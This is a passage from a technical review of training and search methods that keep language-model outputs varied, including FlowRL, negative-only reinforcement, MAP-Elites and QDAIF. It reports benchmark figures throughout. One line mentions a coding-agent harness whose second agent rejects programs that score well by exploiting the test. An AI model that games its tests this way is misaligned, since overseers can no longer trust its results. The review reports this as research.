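| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 418 | 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 0 | 20 |

MARA found 4% to 12% more molecules, and two of the four differences were statistically significant. The molecules were not more varied in structure. On SYNTH at the lower threshold, the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59, which was also a statistically significant difference.

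IPS-GRPO's gains look far larger, but its baseline was much weaker. On SYNTH at 0.85, IPS-GRPO found about as many molecules as REINVENT did in the MARA trial. On ALL-AMIDE, where the IPS trial allowed only 5,000 reward evaluations, REINVENT found just one molecule at the lower threshold. The limit doesn't explain this result, because REINVENT had found 100 after about 1,400 evaluations in the MARA trial, so the two set-ups must differ in some other way.

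The IPS trial also replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with GRPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling. If all the molecules in a group are different, they all have the same frequency, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the scaling.

### Training in proportion to the reward

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, describe their method as a shift from maximising rewards to matching a distribution. They borrow from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to a reward. A small extra network estimates the normalising constant $Z$ for each prompt, and training minimises

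$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - b\,\hat r(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward after GRPO's normalisation within the group and $b$ is 15. For fixed rewards, the loss is zero when $\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)e^{b \hat r(y)}/Z$. This is the target of ordinary training with a KL penalty, with $\beta$ equal to 1/15, so A stays twice as likely as B.

Long answers made this loss unstable, so the researchers divide both log probabilities by the answer's length. This makes the target distribution far sharper. For two 1,000-token answers, a difference of 0.001 in normalised reward changes their relative odds by a factor of about three million. Answers with the same reward and length still have the same relative odds as under the reference model.

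FlowRL improved accuracy. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 38.3% with GRPO and 43.3% with PPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% with FlowRL, 32.5% with GRPO and 32.0% with PPO. GRPO scored higher than FlowRL on one of the six benchmarks, AMC 2023, at both model sizes. On a set of coding problems, pass@16 was 56.3% with FlowRL and 52.3% with GRPO.

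The evidence on variety is weaker. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's answers to competition problems as almost twice as diverse as those of PPO, the most diverse alternative. But it rated wrong answers as well as right ones, and fewer than a quarter were right at either model size, so much of the variety may have been among the wrong answers. On HypoSpace, Sinha and colleagues found that FlowRL recovered 13%, 27% and 11% of the right answers, about the same as GRPO. As rivals, they may not have tuned FlowRL well, but we should expect this result from a method that keeps the standard target's proportions.

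*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which compares probabilities within each sampled group. The target share of each answer is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/a}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/a}},$$

where $a$ sets how strongly the shares depend on reward. The policy's share $q_i$ has the same form, with the answer's average log probability per token in place of $r_i/a$. DMPO adds the average of $(p_i - q_i)^2$ to the GRPO loss. This extra term is smallest when equally rewarded answers of the same length are equally likely, so unlike FlowRL it removes the reference model's imbalance. However, it can't protect an answer that is missing from the group.

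The paper tested DMPO on problems such as finding a short route through many cities. It scored each solution against one from a standard solver, with 0 for invalid solutions. On the text version of the problems, DMPO averaged 43.9% and GRPO averaged 40.1%. On the version with pictures, DMPO averaged 43.1% and GRPO averaged 38.4%. Training with the matching term alone gave 38.5% on the picture version, so the gain required both parts of the loss.

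These figures measure the quality of the solutions, not how many different ones the model finds. A better route earns a higher reward, so the test mainly measures how well the model searches for one very good answer. DMPO's outputs also had lower entropy than GRPO's, which the paper interprets as "structured diversity".

### When the reward passes a bad answer

The table shows four of the targets applied to the example, with $\beta = 0.1$ where a method uses it. Each cell gives the shares of A, B and C.

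| Method | Correct scores (1, 1, 0) | A scored 0.1 too high | C wrongly scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | 67%, 33%, almost 0 | 84%, 16%, almost 0 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| SPL with $\alpha = 0.2$ | 58%, 41%, 0.2% | 70%, 30%, 0.1% | 47%, 33%, 19% |
| MARA | 50%, 50%, almost 0 | 50%, 50%, almost 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 50%, 50%, 0 | 52%, 48%, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

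MARA and inverse probability scaling handle the small error in A's score best, but they do worst when C wrongly receives a passing reward. The standard penalty leaves C's share at 10%, as in the reference model, while these two methods more than triple it.

The difference grows with the number of bad answers. Suppose a thousand different bad texts share C's 10%, and all get a passing reward. The standard target still gives them 10% in total, while SPL gives them 88%, and MARA and inverse probability scaling give them 99.8%. Sinha and colleagues warn that methods like theirs can preserve low-quality outputs if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

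A developer could exclude texts with a very low reference probability, much as Xiao and colleagues do with their threshold. But an original story may also have a low reference probability, so a cutoff strict enough to remove the bad texts could remove some of the rare good answers these methods are meant to promote.

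## Trials that train against bad outputs

Methods that even out the good answers work badly when a bad answer gets a passing score. The opposite approach uses the score only to mark bad answers. In the opening example, which has ninety good answers and one bad one, a single mark against the bad answer removes every error, while ranking the good answers would take ninety accurate scores and gain nothing.

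### Lowering one output or raising another

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 20% and 10% to three good answers, A, B and C, and 30% to a bad answer, D. If training only lowers D by 20 percentage points, A, B and C share those points in proportion to their existing probabilities. If training instead raises A by 20 points, B, C and D lose those points in proportion to theirs. The last column of the table gives the effective number of good answers, calculated from the entropy of A, B and C alone.

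| | A | B | C | D | Effective good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 2.6 |
| D lowered by 20 points | 51% | 26% | 13% | 10% | 2.6 |
| A raised by 20 points | 60% | 13% | 7% | 20% | 2.1 |

Lowering D keeps the balance among the good answers. It also removes more errors than raising A does, because half of A's gain in the last row comes from B and C.

### Learning only from wrong answers

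Ordinary training with verifiable rewards both raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated these two effects. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and scored right answers +1 and wrong ones −1. One copy of the model learned only from the right answers and another only from the wrong ones. A third, trained with a method they call Weighted-REINFORCE, learned from both but gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

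| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 90.6% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6% | 92.4% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

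The model trained only on wrong answers was nearly as accurate on single attempts as the one trained with GRPO, and its pass@256 on MATH stayed at the base model's level. Training only on right answers lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME results show the same pattern, but the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems out of 30. Entropy on the test problems stayed close to the base model's when training used only wrong answers and fell quickly when it used only right ones. Neither entropy nor pass@k measures how varied the right answers to a single problem were.

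The advantage over ordinary training was less clear with the second model, Qwen3-4B, trained and tested with its reasoning mode off. On MATH, learning from wrong answers gave a pass@1 of 94.0% and a pass@64 of 98.0%, while GRPO gave 93.9% and 98.2%. Learning only from right answers did not improve the model.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the results to how each update moves the logits. An update against a wrong answer raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, while an update for a right answer lowers every alternative, including other right answers. This is true of a single update, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the probabilities of answering right and answering wrong sum to one. Raising the probability of a right answer is therefore the same objective as lowering the probability of a wrong one. With infinitely many fresh samples, training for right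 answers and training against wrong ones would move the model in the same direction.

In the example, with a step size of 1, an update against D raises the ratio of A to B from 2 to 2.4. An update for A raises it to 4.5, one for B lowers it to 0.6, and one for C lowers it to 1.6. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio, weighted by how often the model samples each answer, is 0.06 whether training uses only right answers or only wrong ones. So learning from wrong answers also slightly favours the more common good answer, but its updates vary much less. They also stop once the model makes no more mistakes, whereas updates on right answers continue, as they did in the path-finding experiment. Sampling noise probably causes much of the loss of diversity here, although clipping and reusing samples could contribute.

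### Aiming at the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues remove bad outputs by setting an explicit target, the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to right answers. In the example, it gives A, B and C 57%, 29% and 14%. They then train the policy to match it, using a family of divergences with an adjustable setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$D_\alpha(\pi, p_*) = \frac{1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^{\alpha}\, p_*(y)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

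where $p_*$ is the filtered model. This becomes the forward KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the reverse KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

The divergence splits into two parts, one for wrong answers and one for the balance among right ones. If $v$ is the policy's chance of being right and $\pi_v$ is the policy restricted to right answers, then

$$D_\alpha(\pi, p_*) = \frac{1 - v^{\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + v^{\alpha} D_\alpha(\pi_v, p_*).$$

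For example, a varied policy might be wrong 5% of the time but give A, B and C in the target's proportions. A narrow policy might be wrong only 1% of the time but give A in 96% of its right answers and B and C in 2% each. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the varied policy has a divergence of 0.05 from the target and the narrow one 0.75. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the divergences are 5.0 and about 1.4, so the narrow policy is now closer to the target.

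In training, each sampled answer earns

$$R(y) = \min\!\left(\Big(\frac{p_*(y)}{\pi(y)}\Big)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right),$$

minus the average for the other answers to the same problem. A wrong answer earns −1 before that subtraction, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A right answer earns more if the policy gives it less often than the target does. Suppose the policy has drifted to 80% A, 10% B, 5% C and 5% D. At $\alpha = 0$, A earns −0.29 and B and C earn +1.86 each, so training restores the rarer answers. At $\alpha = 0.999$, all three earn almost exactly 0, and the score does little more than mark D as bad. That is close to ordinary training without a KL penalty.

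Calculating $p_*$ requires the base model's success rate on each problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated this rate from the four answers they sampled per problem, and found no clear benefit from estimating it in advance with 128 answers.

They tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They measured precision with pass@1 and coverage with pass@256. The last column gives the entropy of the premises, the earlier results that the proofs cite.

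| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Filtering, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| Filtering, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| Filtering, $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Changing $\alpha$ trades precision for coverage fairly smoothly. At the low setting of $\alpha = 0.25$, the model solved 177 of the 200 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 173 before training and 162 after GRPO. It gained seven problems over the base model and lost three. Its single attempts were still more accurate than the base model's.

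These figures support the claim that plain GRPO loses coverage unnecessarily, but they don't show that the new divergences are the only remedy. GRPO with a strong KL penalty came within three problems of the best coverage. A version of GRPO that gives extra credit to unlikely proofs scored 67.7% and 86.0%, about the same as filtering at $\alpha = 0.9$. The entropy figures include failed proofs, so they don't measure variety among correct proofs alone. Kruszewski and colleagues add that training with low values of $\alpha$ is unstable unless the reward is capped at 10, because a correct answer that the policy has become very unlikely to produce would otherwise earn an enormous reward. Their evidence comes from one model and one task.

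### Training on answers that people dislike

Outside mathematics, the bad examples usually come from people. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found that the preferred answers in safety datasets were often only slightly less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some were toxic themselves. They therefore kept only the rejected answers. Simply lowering the probability of these can damage a model, so they also sample answers from the model itself. With $y_1,\dots,y_K$ as these samples and $y_l$ as the rejected answer, the loss in their experiments is

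$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O) uses the DPO loss but replaces the preferred answer with an average over eleven of the model's own answers.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts. A reward model rated harm, with lower scores meaning less harm, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B.

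| Training | Harm score | Helpfulness score | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| Lowering rejected answers by gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| D²O loss without the model's own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D²O without special instructions for sampling | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

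D²O reduced harm the most but made the model somewhat less helpful. It also raises the probability of the model's own answers, so it is not purely negative training. To get better answers, Duan and colleagues prompted the model with various instructions, including moral ones. Without those instructions, nearly all of the improvement disappeared. The results show that developers can do without human-labelled good answers, but not that marking bad answers is enough. Duan and colleagues measured harm and quality, not whether the good answers stayed varied.

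Later work has looked at which bad examples are most useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses those answers as negative examples. It cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers.

### Where the probability goes

Training against a bad answer can also make a good answer less likely if the two are similar. The proportional sharing in the four-answer example assumes that the model can lower D's probability without changing how it ranks A, B and C. In a real network, outputs share parameters, so an update against one answer also affects answers that the network represents in a similar way. This helps when the bad outputs are alike, since one update can make many of them less likely.

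*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) studied this problem in DPO. The DPO loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability compares with the rejected one's, so the loss can improve while both probabilities fall. If the preferred answer drops from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the ratio rises from 2 to 10, but 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other outputs. The paper calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers.

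In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt, where it had to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

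Their theory explains how training can make an opposite answer more likely. DPO moves the model in the direction that leads from its representation of the rejected answer to its representation of the preferred one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model placed words on a single scale, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" would move it up the scale, which can also make "Yes" more likely because "Yes" is further up.

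The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers per unsafe request, and ranked refusals above other answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO had to train against one refusal to favour the other. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

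Razin and colleagues developed a score to predict which pairs cause displacement, based on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an imitation term for the preferred answers also prevented it, but refusals rose less than with filtering. The filtering remedy is consistent with using a score that separates bad outputs from good ones but doesn't rank similar outputs against each other. They note that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training, where DPO usually works well.

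### When removing one bad answer leaves many others

Suppose a problem has one right answer and 999 wrong ones, each with a probability of 0.1%, and the model treats them as unrelated. Eliminating one wrong answer raises the probability of the right one to only 0.1001%, and eliminating half of them raises it to 0.2%. A single update towards the right answer, with a step size of 1, raises it from 0.1% to 0.27%. Training against a bad output therefore does little to move the model towards good ones, unless it already favours them.

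Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mirage or Method?* that negative-only training helped mainly on tasks the model could already do well, as measured by pass@k, such as mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B. The model learned little from it on unfamiliar logic puzzles, although standard reinforcement learning raised the same model's accuracy on one set from 1.5% to 42.6%. Negative-only training still kept entropy stable, so a model's outputs can stay varied even when it doesn't learn to solve the problems.

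When Chen and colleagues penalised wrong answers on problems where all eight samples were wrong, pass@256 rose. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because their model was specialised in mathematics and could already solve most of the test problems within 256 attempts.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also trained separately on right and wrong answers, using three models. For a mathematical Qwen model, training only on wrong answers matched the pass@32 of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both. It damaged the performance of a model that had learned reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steadily improving, and the model eventually wrote garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties move probability away from likely tokens,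 some of it to irrelevant ones. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of negative-only training, but not with Weighted-REINFORCE.

Penalties can reduce variety too. Tang and colleagues found that entropy fell faster when they increased the penalty on tokens that were already unlikely. If good answers A and B have probabilities of 90% and 9%, and a bad answer has 1%, one update against the bad answer with a step size of 1 raises the ratio of A to B from 10 to about 22. Such updates are rare when training samples from the model itself, because the model rarely gives the bad answer. But training on a fixed set of bad examples can keep penalising a text that the model would almost never write.

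Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on the mathematical Qwen model by giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones. In Weighted-REINFORCE, right answers get a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

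## Search methods that keep the best of each kind

The training methods described so far all change a model's probabilities. Quality-diversity search can leave the model unchanged and collect varied outputs in a separate archive. Each output still gets a single quality score, but the search compares it only with the scores of similar outputs. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, in which software improves designs over many generations by making altered copies and keeping some of them.

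### From novelty search to local competition

An evolutionary search normally keeps the designs with the highest scores. This can lead to a dead end if the route to the best design passes through designs that score badly. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this problem deception. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the score and keeps the designs that differ most from what the search has already found. A design's novelty is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours,

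$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest design among the current ones and an archive of earlier ones.

A novel design can still perform badly. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, evolved the bodies of simulated creatures and the small neural networks that controlled them. A creature's score was the distance it travelled, and its novelty depended on its height, mass and number of moving joints. A very tall, light creature can't travel as far as a medium-sized one, so it loses when all creatures compete together, even if it is the best possible creature of its shape. The researchers therefore gave each creature a local score, which counted how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in body shape it out-travelled.

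The experiment compared four versions of the search, with 15 runs of each. Novelty combined with competition among all creatures produced the creature that travelled furthest. Novelty with local competition had a lower maximum distance but produced better movers within each body type. A typical run ended with one-legged hoppers, crab-like creatures and four-legged walkers, whereas the versions with competition among all creatures usually converged on one body plan. Novelty alone covered the range of bodies as well as local competition, but typical runs produced no creatures that could move effectively.

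### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the neighbours with a fixed grid. The user chooses a quality score and a few descriptors, which are features that define different kinds of solution, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid of cells, and each cell holds at most one solution, called its elite. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

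1. Generate some random solutions and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its elite, or combine it with another elite.
3. Measure the new solution's quality and descriptors, which determine its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, store the new solution there. If it is occupied, replace the elite only if the new solution has a higher quality score.
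5. Repeat from step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

In step 2, a mediocre elite in an unusual cell is as likely to become a parent as the best elite in the grid.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to recognise patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. The descriptors were a network's total connection cost and its modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites beat an ordinary evolutionary search, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling on all four measures, including the quality of the best single network, which was all the ordinary search was trying to improve. The ancestors of good networks often came from distant parts of the grid, so solutions that an ordinary search would have discarded probably led to better ones. Mouret and Clune describe these data as preliminary.

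### A grid of short stories

Suppose we sort stories by tone (funny, tender or eerie) and ending (happy or tragic), which gives six cells, and a judge scores each story from 0 to 1. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a story. The QD score, short for quality-diversity score, adds up the quality of all the elites:

$$\mathrm{QD} = \sum_{\text{filled cells } c} f(\text{elite of } c).$$

The table follows six new stories in order.

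| New story | Quality | What happens | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny, happy ending | 0.60 | Fills an empty cell | 17% | 0.60 |
| Eerie, tragic ending | 0.50 | Fills an empty cell | 33% | 1.10 |
| Funny, happy ending | 0.80 | Replaces the 0.60 story | 33% | 1.30 |
| Eerie, happy ending | 0.30 | Fills an empty cell | 50% | 1.60 |
| Funny, happy ending | 0.70 | Discarded | 50% | 1.60 |
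| Eerie, tragic ending | 0.55 | Replaces the 0.50 story | 50% | 1.65 |

The final archive holds stories that score 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30. Keeping the three highest-scoring stories regardless of kind would leave scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, all from funny stories with happy endings. *GAE* (2026), a paper on searching for scientific programs, points out that the QD score can never decrease under the replacement rule.

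Quality is still a scalar reward here, but a funny story is never compared with an eerie one. If the judge scored every funny story 0.1 too high, the archive would contain the same stories. In training with a weak KL penalty, the same error could make a model write almost only funny stories. The linearity proof doesn't apply to the QD score because, as with the set scores discussed earlier, how much a story adds depends on the other stories.

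However, the archive keeps only one story per cell, so if a model wrote ninety equally good stories, all funny with happy endings, eighty-nine would be lost. A bad story also stays in the archive if nothing better reaches its cell, as the 0.30 story does, and it raises the QD score. In the opening example, the archive would keep the bad output unless it shared a cell with a good one. A user who wants only good stories therefore also needs to set a minimum score.

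### A language model that judges quality and kind

A program can easily measure a robot's height, but not the tone of a story. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to judge such qualities and to carry out other steps of the MAP-Elites loop. One model reads a few texts, including one from the archive, and writes a new one. Another model answers yes or no to whether the new text is good or fits the topic, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" determine the quality score. A similar question, such as whether the story is romance or horror, determines its cell in the archive.

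The researchers used this method, QDAIF, to write opinions about eating vegetables, sorted from negative to positive, and stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre, ending or both. Each run had 2,000 iterations. By the judge model's scores, QDAIF had a higher QD score than four alternatives on every task. One alternative searched for quality alone by keeping the 100 best texts as examples for new ones. It didn't clearly beat sampling from a fixed prompt, and on stories sorted by genre it often did worse.

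Human readers saw a smaller advantage. The researchers and some colleagues rated samples and sorted them into kinds without knowing which method had produced each text. In the table's human QD score, a set of texts gets credit for each kind that the reader recognised.

| Method | Human QD score | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Fixed prompt with three examples | 0.767 | 4.13 |
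| Same examples in shuffled order | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Examples drawn from all earlier outputs | 0.606 | 3.30 |

QDAIF barely beat the fixed prompt, whose texts had the highest quality rating. The researchers had chosen its three examples to cover different kinds, so the prompt already encouraged variety.

In another test, GPT-4 wrote poems and rated them from 1 to 10. The grid had five forms and five tones, so the highest possible QD score was 250. After 200 iterations, QDAIF scored 130, compared with 99 for repeatedly rewriting one poem and 76 for just asking for poems. Some cells, including those for limericks, stayed empty. The researchers then changed the rewriting prompt to name a random form and tone, but this version only matched a simpler method that asked for a new poem with a random form and tone each time. The archive did help with an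 older version of GPT-4. When a model understands the names of the kinds, naming them in the prompt may give much of the variety without a search.

### Learning what counts as different

People can often tell which of two images is more like a third without being able to define a scale for the difference. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn descriptors from such judgements. Their method, QDHF, gives each solution a position $z$ in a space with only a few dimensions. If a person judges the first solution more similar to the second than to the third, training minimises

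$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big),$$

where $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the third solution is further from the first than the second is by at least $m$. The coordinates of $z$ then serve as the descriptors. As the search finds new solutions, the researchers collect more judgements and update the space. Unlike a reward model, QDHF learns which outputs are alike, not which are better.

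In two simulated tasks, the true descriptors were known. They were the final position of a robot arm's tip in one task and the final position of a robot in a maze in the other. The researchers computed the similarity judgements from these positions instead of asking people. The table shows the share of cells filled on a grid of the true positions. AURORA is an earlier method that learns descriptors without similarity judgements, and the version used here keeps updating them.

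| Task | Descriptors | Solutions found at any time | Solutions in the final archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | True positions | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Robot arm | QDHF | 77.3% | 59.9% |
| Robot arm | AURORA | 63.2% | 18.9% |
| Maze | True positions | 52.7% | 52.6% |
| Maze | QDHF | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| Maze | AURORA | 46.7% | 22.8% |

QDHF found almost as many kinds of solution as a search with the true descriptors, but its archive lost many of them. Solutions that belonged in different cells of the true grid must often have shared a cell under the learned descriptors, where the archive kept only the best one.

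Ding and colleagues used QDHF to search over the inputs of the image generator Stable Diffusion, with a model trained on human similarity judgements in place of human judges. Compared with a baseline that generated the same number of images at random and kept those that best matched the prompt, QDHF raised the average distance between images from 0.405 to 0.517 and matched the prompts about equally well. The same similarity model guided the search and measured this distance, which weakens the result, but a blind user study supports it. People found QDHF's images more varied in 66.7% of comparisons and the baseline's in 24.8%, and they preferred QDHF's images by 58.4% to 31.9%. The experiments did not include text generation.

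### Searching with examples or with prompt embeddings

In *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024) show the model a larger part of the archive. Each line of the prompt lists a solution's quality, its descriptors and the solution itself. The last line gives only a target quality, about 20% above the best in the list, and the descriptors of a chosen cell, such as an empty one. The model then fills in a solution.

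The solutions were lists of numbers rather than texts. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method beat MAP-Elites on two mathematical functions and was competitive with it on a robot arm task. Given only quality scores and no descriptors, the model still found good individual solutions but filled few cells. Lim and colleagues say the method can perform poorly when the examples have no clear pattern.

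Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, search over the model's input instead. They put eight artificial tokens before the prompt and alter the tokens' embeddings, about 32,000 numbers in total, while the language model stays fixed. An archive stores each text with the embeddings that produced it. The descriptors combine a text's meaning with measurable features. For programs, these include length, complexity and use of loops or recursion. For stories, they are sentiment, formality and readability.

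The table compares this method, QD-LLM, with QDAIF and ordinary sampling, each with a budget of 500 evaluations. The last column divides the QD score by coverage. Within each task, this ratio is proportional to the average quality of the elites.

| Task | Method | Coverage | QD score | QD score divided by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Ordinary sampling | 0.19 | 14.2 | 75 |
| Programs | QDAIF | 0.28 | 18.6 | 66 |
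| Programs | QD-LLM | 0.41 | 26.3 | 64 |
| Stories | Ordinary sampling | 0.26 | 36.4 | 140 |
| Stories | QDAIF | 0.37 | 44.8 | 121 |
| Stories | QD-LLM | 0.52 | 63.3 | 122 |

QD-LLM's gain over QDAIF came from filling more cells, not from better elites, and ordinary sampling had the highest average elite quality. For programs, quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The archive has 1,024 cells, so coverage of 0.41 means about 420 are filled. If the QD score is the sum that the paper defines, only about 26 of those cells contain a working program.

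### AlphaEvolve and its successors

The best-known use of such an archive with language models is to search for one excellent solution. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind coding agent in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a fast Gemini model supplies a wide range of ideas and a stronger model supplies better ones. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling method that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and that it sped up a key piece of code in Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. In later work on 67 mathematics problems, AlphaEvolve often matched the best known result and sometimes improved on it, according to *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025).

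AlphaEvolve's developers say only briefly that MAP-Elites inspired its database of programs, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, shows one way to build such a database. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better algorithms for retrieving documents, has a similar design. It divides the programs into groups called islands, each with its own grid. The grid's two descriptors are the length of the code and its edit distance from other programs, which is the number of characters that would have to change. From time to time, some of the best programs on each island move to neighbouring islands. According to the paper, always modifying the best program would soon stall the search.

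*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its search surpassed AlphaEvolve's results on the test problems only when it used MAP-Elites. Moving programs between islands also helped, but moving too many reduced diversity. Code length and edit distance are crude descriptors, however, because two programs that perform the same calculation can fill different cells if one is longer.

Some archives are also small. By default, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps 10 programs as inspiration and always includes the current best among the five it shows the model.

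Work in 2026 has mostly adapted this design to new fields or fixed weaknesses in it. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) applies it to geographical data analysis and adds expert knowledge that OpenEvolve lacks. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a second agent, which rejects programs that score well by exploiting the test.

### Choosing the kinds

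An archive preserves only the differences that its descriptors measure. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories included little about how the two characters interacted. They note that a search over genres wouldn't try both first-person and third-person narration unless someone added point of view as a descriptor.

Descriptors can also exclude original work. In *MAP-Elites with Transverse Assessment for Multimodal Problems in Creative Domains*, Zammit, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024) generated descriptions and cover images for imaginary video games. They sorted the descriptions into 16 topics found in an online game store and discarded any that didn't clearly fit one topic. An original game that mixed several topics could therefore fail to enter the archive, however good it was.

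More descriptors would preserve more differences, but the number of cells grows quickly. With five ranges per descriptor, two descriptors give 25 cells and six give 15,625. A search of 2,000 texts would leave most of the 15,625 cells empty. Few stories would share a cell and compete, so the archive would keep almost all of them.

### Judges that make mistakes

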